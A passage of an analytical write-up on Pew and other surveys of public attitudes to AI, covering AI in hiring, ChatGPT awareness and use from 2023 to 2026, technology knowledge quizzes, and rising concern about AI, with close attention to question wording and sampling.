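or 47%. This is the highest it could be, and it is still 15 points below the 62% for workers generally. So people without jobs could explain at most 19 of the 34 points, assuming that workers were at least as likely as others to expect a major impact on workers generally. That seems a safe assumption, because workers had heard more about AI in hiring, and people who had heard a lot were more likely to expect major effects.

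The true contribution is probably much smaller, judging by a related question about whether AI would help or hurt. Pew Research Center's *Workers’ views on the risk of AI to their jobs* (2023) gives the answers for working adults alone. (Pew corrected these figures in January 2024, so older quotations of them may be wrong.)

| AI at work will | Workers generally (all adults) | You personally (all adults) | You personally (working adults) |
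|---|---|---|---|
| Help more than hurt | 13% | 16% | 19% |
| Hurt more than help | 32% | 15% | 17% |
| Help and hurt equally | 32% | 30% | 34% |
| Not sure | 22% | 38% | 31% |

Among people with jobs, 17% expected to be hurt, only two points more than among all adults and far below the 32% who thought workers generally would be hurt. The share who were not sure differed more, at 31% of workers and 38% of all adults, which implies that about half of the people without jobs were unsure.

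Part of the remaining gap may be reasonable. If AI transformed a quarter of all jobs, many people would call that a major impact on workers generally, and most workers could still be right to expect little change in their own jobs. A 58-year-old worker could also expect to retire long before the 20 years are up. The survey's wording may also have widened the gap. Just before these questions, Pew told all respondents that some employers were using AI "even to do jobs humans used to do", which may have made them think more about other people's jobs than their own.

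A newer survey suggests that the gap extends beyond work. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). According to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026), 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society and 16% expected a positive one. For their own lives, the figures were 31% and 23%. People were again more pessimistic about AI's effect on others than on themselves, even though this question, unlike one about jobs, also applied to retired people. The two surveys cannot show whether the gap has narrowed, because the 2022 questions were about the workplace and the 2026 ones were about AI in general.

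### Later surveys

Newer polls on AI in hiring differ too much from Pew's to show a trend. An August 2026 TechRadar article, *Workers are hitting back at employer plans to use AI*, reported that 64% of Britons rejected using AI to filter job applications. The figure appears to come from a YouGov (2026) question about whether using AI to "help narrow down job applicants" was acceptable. In Pew's survey, 41% opposed AI reviewing applications. Opposition may have grown, but the 23-point gap could also come from differences in country or wording, or from YouGov's use of an opt-in panel.

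In a 2026 survey by JFF (Jobs for the Future), a US non-profit, 26% of respondents said AI had made it harder for them to get a job, 28% said it had made it easier and 46% said it had made no difference. Applicants may not know when software has rejected them, so these answers measure only what people have noticed.

The best comparison on AI at work is a Pew survey of 5,273 employed adults in October 2024. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 52% were worried about AI's use in the workplace, and 32% expected it to leave them with fewer job opportunities. That 32% is nearly twice the 17% of workers who in 2022 expected AI to hurt them more than help them, though the questions differ somewhat, since a worker can expect fewer job opportunities and still think AI will help them more than hurt them overall.

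In September 2025, 21% of workers surveyed by Pew said they did at least some of their work with AI, up from 16% about a year earlier, according to SSRS, a survey research company. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, cited a study by Gallup and two partners in which 28% of employees used AI at least weekly. The difference between 21% and 28% does not measure growth, because Pew asked how much of a person's work involved AI, while Gallup and its partners asked how often they used it.

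In 2022 the people who had heard most about AI in hiring were the most likely to favour it. But opinion of AI in general has become more negative, so support may not grow as AI becomes more familiar. In June 2026, 52% of adults told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, according to SSRS. Pew also noted rising worry about job losses in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

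## ChatGPT use and public knowledge of AI, 2023

Vogels is the only named author of *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT*, a short read published by Pew Research Center on 24 May 2023. Pew surveyed 10,701 members of its American Trends Panel between 13 and 19 March, less than four months after OpenAI released the chatbot. It found that 58% of U.S. adults had heard of ChatGPT and 14% had used it. The margin of error was 1.4 percentage points.

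### Awareness and use in March 2023

Awareness of ChatGPT rose with education. About eight in ten people with a postgraduate degree had heard of it, compared with 71% of those with only a bachelor's degree, 59% with some college education and 41% with a high school education or less. Asian adults (78%) were more likely to have heard of it than White adults (about six in ten) or Black and Hispanic adults (roughly half). Men and people under 30 were also more likely than others to know of it.

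Pew asked about ChatGPT by name, rather than about chatbots or large language models in general, because of the attention it had attracted. ChatGPT had passed 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch. The question did not count people who had used only a rival chatbot, but that probably mattered little in early 2023. Even in February 2026, when there were many more rivals, 44% of adults used ChatGPT and 49% used any chatbot, so a question about ChatGPT alone would have missed only about a tenth of chatbot users.

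Some of Vogels's figures are shares of all adults and others are shares of people who had heard of ChatGPT. The 14% who had used it are a share of all adults. As a share of those who had heard of it, they come to

0.14 / 0.58 ≈ 0.24

or about 24%. Confusingly, 14% is also the figure for using ChatGPT to learn something new, but there it counts only people who had heard of it. Both sets of figures are in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 123 Internet Topline* (2023), the document that gives the exact questions and answers:

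| Had used ChatGPT | Of those who had heard of it | Of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| For entertainment | 19% | 11% |
| To learn something new | 14% | 8% |
| For tasks at work | 12% (workers only) | 5% |
| For at least one of these | about 24% | 14% |

Comparisons by race also depend on whether the percentages are based on all adults or only those who had heard of ChatGPT. Among those who had heard of it, White adults were less likely than Black, Hispanic or Asian adults to have used it for each purpose. But Black and Hispanic adults were less likely to have heard of it, so their lead over White adults would be smaller among all adults. The age gap would hold on either basis. Among those who had heard of ChatGPT, 31% of people under 30 had used it for entertainment, compared with 4% of people aged 65 and over.

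Pew asked the 1,337 users how useful ChatGPT had been to them. Fifteen percent said extremely useful, 20% very, 39% somewhat, 21% not very and 6% not at all. Vogels wrote that a majority had found it at least somewhat useful, though about half of that majority chose "somewhat". Among users under 50, 38% said it was extremely or very useful, compared with 24% of older users. These users were curious enough to try a new product within months of its launch, so their ratings are a poor guide to what everyone else would have thought of it.

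### From 14% to 44%

TechSpot reported that only 14% of Americans had "ever used" ChatGPT. Pew had asked about using it for entertainment, learning and work, not about ever using it, so someone who had used it only to draft a wedding speech might have said no to all three. The mistake is understandable, because a subheading in Pew's short read described the 14% as the share who had "tried" ChatGPT.

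Pew first asked "Have you ever used ChatGPT?" in July 2023. It asked a random half of the sample this question and the other half an older question about using ChatGPT for three purposes. *Most Americans haven’t used ChatGPT* reports that 24% of those who had heard of ChatGPT had used it, or 18% of all adults.

The split sample gives some idea of how comparable the two questions are. In the half that answered the older question, 15% of all adults had used ChatGPT for entertainment, so at least 15% had used it for one of the three purposes. The broader question can therefore have added only about three points, give or take chance. The true difference may be zero. In March the share for any purpose was 14/11 of the share for entertainment, and the same ratio in July would give

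15% × 14/11 ≈ 19%

which is practically the same as 18%. Most of the rise from 14% to 18% was therefore probably real.

More people hearing of ChatGPT could account for all of that rise. The last column of the table below is calculated from the other two, except for July 2023. The later figures come from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 164* (2025) and *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT*.

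| | Had heard of ChatGPT | Had used it, of all adults | Had used it, of those who had heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 58% | 14% | 24% |
| July 2023 | 72% | 18% | 24% |
| February 2024 | 66% | 23% | 35% |
| February–March 2025 | 79% | 34% | 43% |

Between March and July 2023, the share of people who had used ChatGPT among those who knew of it did not change. After that, use grew mainly because more of the people who knew of it began to use it. The fall in awareness from 72% to 66% is odd, since millions of people are unlikely to have forgotten about ChatGPT in seven months. Samples of about 5,000 rarely differ that much by chance, so the surveys may have differed in some other way, such as in the questions asked just before the one about ChatGPT.

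The latest figure for ChatGPT use is 44%, from February 2026, but Pew had changed the question again. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), respondents saw a list of chatbots and said which they "ever use". Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up would have said yes to the old question but should say no to the new one, so the ten-point rise since 2025 probably understates the growth. Pew's chart marks the change of wording and starts with the 18% from July 2023, leaving out Vogels's 14%. Use has probably about tripled since March 2023, but that estimate combines three different questions.

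The questions about purposes are better for tracking change, because Pew kept their wording the same for two years:

| Had used ChatGPT | March 2023 | July 2023 | Feb 2024 | Feb–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For entertainment (all adults) | 11% | 15% | 17% | 22% |
| To learn something new (all adults) | 8% | 14% | 17% | 26% |
| For tasks at work (workers) | 8% | 12% | 20% | 28% |

Entertainment was the most common use of ChatGPT at first, but it grew the least. This is consistent with people trying ChatGPT for fun before finding other uses for it.

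Use has also spread to older people, as the figures in Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* show:

| Use of ChatGPT | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (July) | 33% | 21% | 13% | 4% |
| 2024 | 43% | 27% | 17% | 6% |
| 2025 | 58% | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 2026 (new wording) | 61% | 55% | 37% | 19% |

In the last year, use rose by 14 points among people aged 30 to 49 but by only three among those under 30. The youngest group may have few potential new users left. The new wording could also have lowered that group's figure if more young people had tried ChatGPT and stopped using it.

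Pew's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) was still citing the February survey in October 2026, reporting that about half of adults use chatbots. Only 8% were using them for information about the midterm elections.

### The knowledge surveys of 2019 and 2023

In May 2023, two months after the ChatGPT survey, Sidoti and Vogels tested what 5,101 panel members knew about technology. Pew asked them to answer nine multiple-choice questions off the top of their heads and to choose "Not sure" if they didn't know. The median score was five; 26% got at least seven right, and 4% got all nine.

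| Question | Right | Wrong | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of four passwords is most secure | 87% | 3% | 10% |
| Which companies Elon Musk ran in April 2023 | 80% | 6% | 14% |
| What Facebook renamed itself | 77% | 2% | 20% |
| What website cookies do | 67% | 13% | 19% |
| Which picture shows two-factor authentication | 48% | 39% | 13% |
| What a deepfake is | 42% | 8% | 50% |
| How large language models produce answers | 32% | 15% | 53% |
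| Whether the US has a national data privacy law | 23% | 24% | 52% |
| Below what age websites need a parent's consent to collect data | 21% | 38% | 40% |

On the question about language models, 32% correctly answered that the models create a response from word patterns and relationships learned from internet text. Nine percent thought the models search the internet and summarise the top results, 4% thought they fill in a pre-written response, and 3% thought they shuffle keywords from the question at random. Of the 47% who chose an answer, about two-thirds (68%) were right.

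Some of the 32% were probably lucky guesses. Suppose that everyone who answered wrongly was guessing, and that guesses fell evenly on the four options. There would then be one lucky guess for every three wrong ones, and the share who really recognised the answer would be

32 − 15/3 = 27

or 27%. In fact the wrong answers were not evenly spread, so some of these people were probably mistaken and not guessing. The true figure is likely to be somewhere between 27% and 32%. The same reasoning is much harsher on the privacy law question, which had only two answers apart from "Not sure". Slightly more people were wrong than right, which is about what they would have scored by tossing a coin.

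A deepfake is a realistic computer-generated image, video or recording of something that did not happen. Half of adults were not sure what the word meant, but very few got it wrong. On both AI questions the gaps by education and age were large:

| Answered correctly | High school or less | College graduates | Under 30 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 17% | 49% | 45% | 15% |
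| Deepfakes | 28% | 57% | 60% | 24% |

Men were also more likely than women to correctly answer the questions about language models (41% against 23%) and deepfakes (53% against 31%). The report breaks down only correct answers by gender, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from knowledge and how much from men being more willing to guess.

Many people who knew how ChatGPT works had never used it. In May, 32% of adults correctly answered a question about how it works, but only 18% had used it by July. Even if all of those users had answered correctly, at least 14% of adults did so without having used it.

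Vogels had done a similar survey four years earlier. *Americans and Digital Knowledge in 2019* (Vogels and Anderson, 2019) reports how 4,272 panel members answered ten questions, none of them about AI, in June 2019. The median score was four, and 2% got everything right. As in 2023, people with more education scored much higher. College graduates had a median of six correct answers, compared with three for people with a high school education or less.

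The 2019 quiz was harder than the 2023 one, so the rise in scores from four out of ten to five out of nine does not show that Americans learned more about technology. In 2019, 15% of respondents could identify Jack Dorsey, then the head of Twitter, from a photograph, and 24% knew what private browsing hides. The question with the most correct answers that year, about where phishing scams can occur, had 67%, while three of the 2023 questions each had more than 75%.

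Pew asked about two topics in both years. The share of people who knew what cookies do rose from 63% to 67%, and the share who could identify two-factor authentication rose from 28% to 48%. Pew did not present either change as a trend. The increase for two-factor authentication is far too large to be chance. Many people had probably encountered it when logging in, but easier pictures in the question could also explain part of the increase.

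### What the quiz measures

When the 2019 results came out, Anderson told *Fortune* that such a survey gives "a better concept of what digital life is today" (Abril, 2019). The quiz suits that modest aim. The answers to single questions are more informative than the total score, which is harder to defend as a measure of skill because knowing which companies Musk ran counts as much as recognising a secure password.

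Even correct answers on the quiz show only that someone can pick out a definition. In her May short read, Vogels had warned that ChatGPT sometimes makes things up and cites sources that do not exist, but the quiz had no question about this. A person could give the right answer about word patterns and still trust an invented reference. A question about whether ChatGPT can cite an article that nobody wrote would test more directly whether people understand the risk.

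The answer that Pew counted as correct in 2023 is also dated. Many chatbots now search the web and summarise what they find, which is close to the option that Pew counted as wrong. A language model still composes the sentences from learned patterns, but much of the content may come from pages it has just retrieved. Users can see this, and Pew found in February 2026 that 60% of adults read the AI summaries above search results. If Pew repeated its question unchanged, more people might choose the search option because they had seen chatbots search, and Pew would record a decline in public knowledge.

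A newer Searchlight Institute survey, described in *How do people think AI works?* (2026), found much less public understanding of AI. Only 28% of respondents knew that a chatbot guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned, while 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script, and 6% thought a person writes each reply. Regular users did no better, with 27% answering correctly.

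These shares add up to 100%, so there was apparently no "not sure" option. That probably explains much of the contrast with Pew, where only 15% were wrong. But if Pew's 53% had been made to guess and had done so at random, a quarter of them would have been right, and the total would have been

32 + 53/4 ≈ 45

or 45%, well above 28%. The two surveys had different samples and different wrong answers, so knowledge need not have fallen. A likelier reading is that many people who would tell Pew they are not sure have a vague picture of a chatbot as a kind of search engine, and choose the database when they have to choose something. Pew's finding that two-thirds of those who answered were right depends on having let these people opt out.

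Pew's own 2026 survey had questions about familiarity with AI but no comparable quiz. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) reported in *What do Americans think AI is?* that 48% of adults had heard a lot about AI, up from 26% in December 2022. Asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots and 8% robots or science fiction. Eighteen percent were extremely or very confident in their ability to use a chatbot. The Searchlight result suggests that such confidence is not good evidence that people know how chatbots work.

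### Concern about AI

Vogels wrote in May 2023 that the low use of ChatGPT was in line with a 2021 survey in which more Americans were concerned than excited about AI. Pew has repeated that question every year since, and the results are in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026):

| Feeling about more AI in daily life | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
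|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 2021 question had a longer introduction, but the wording has been the same since. Nearly all of the change came in the first eight months of 2023, when concern rose by 14 points. Pew took the December 2022 reading in the same week as its survey on AI in hiring, so that survey predates the shift. People might well have been more hostile to AI in hiring if Pew had asked them the following summer.

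Use of ChatGPT has more than doubled since 2023, even though about half of adults have remained more concerned than excited about AI. Concern has risen in some age groups and fallen in others. According to Pew Research Center, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55% between 2023 and 2026 among people under 30, the heaviest users of ChatGPT, and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Even if the margin of error were five points for each group in each year, the margin for these changes would be about seven points, so neither is likely to be due to chance.

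Worry seems to keep some people from using chatbots. In the February 2026 survey, Pew Research Center asked the 51% of adults who do not use them why. Sixty percent said a lack of interest was a major reason, 54% cited concern about their personal information, and 45% did not trust chatbots to be accurate. Only 20% of these non-users thought they were at least somewhat likely to use one in the next year. That 20% is about 10% of all adults (0.51 × 0.20), so if they all started and nobody else started or stopped, the share using chatbots would rise from 49% to about 59%.
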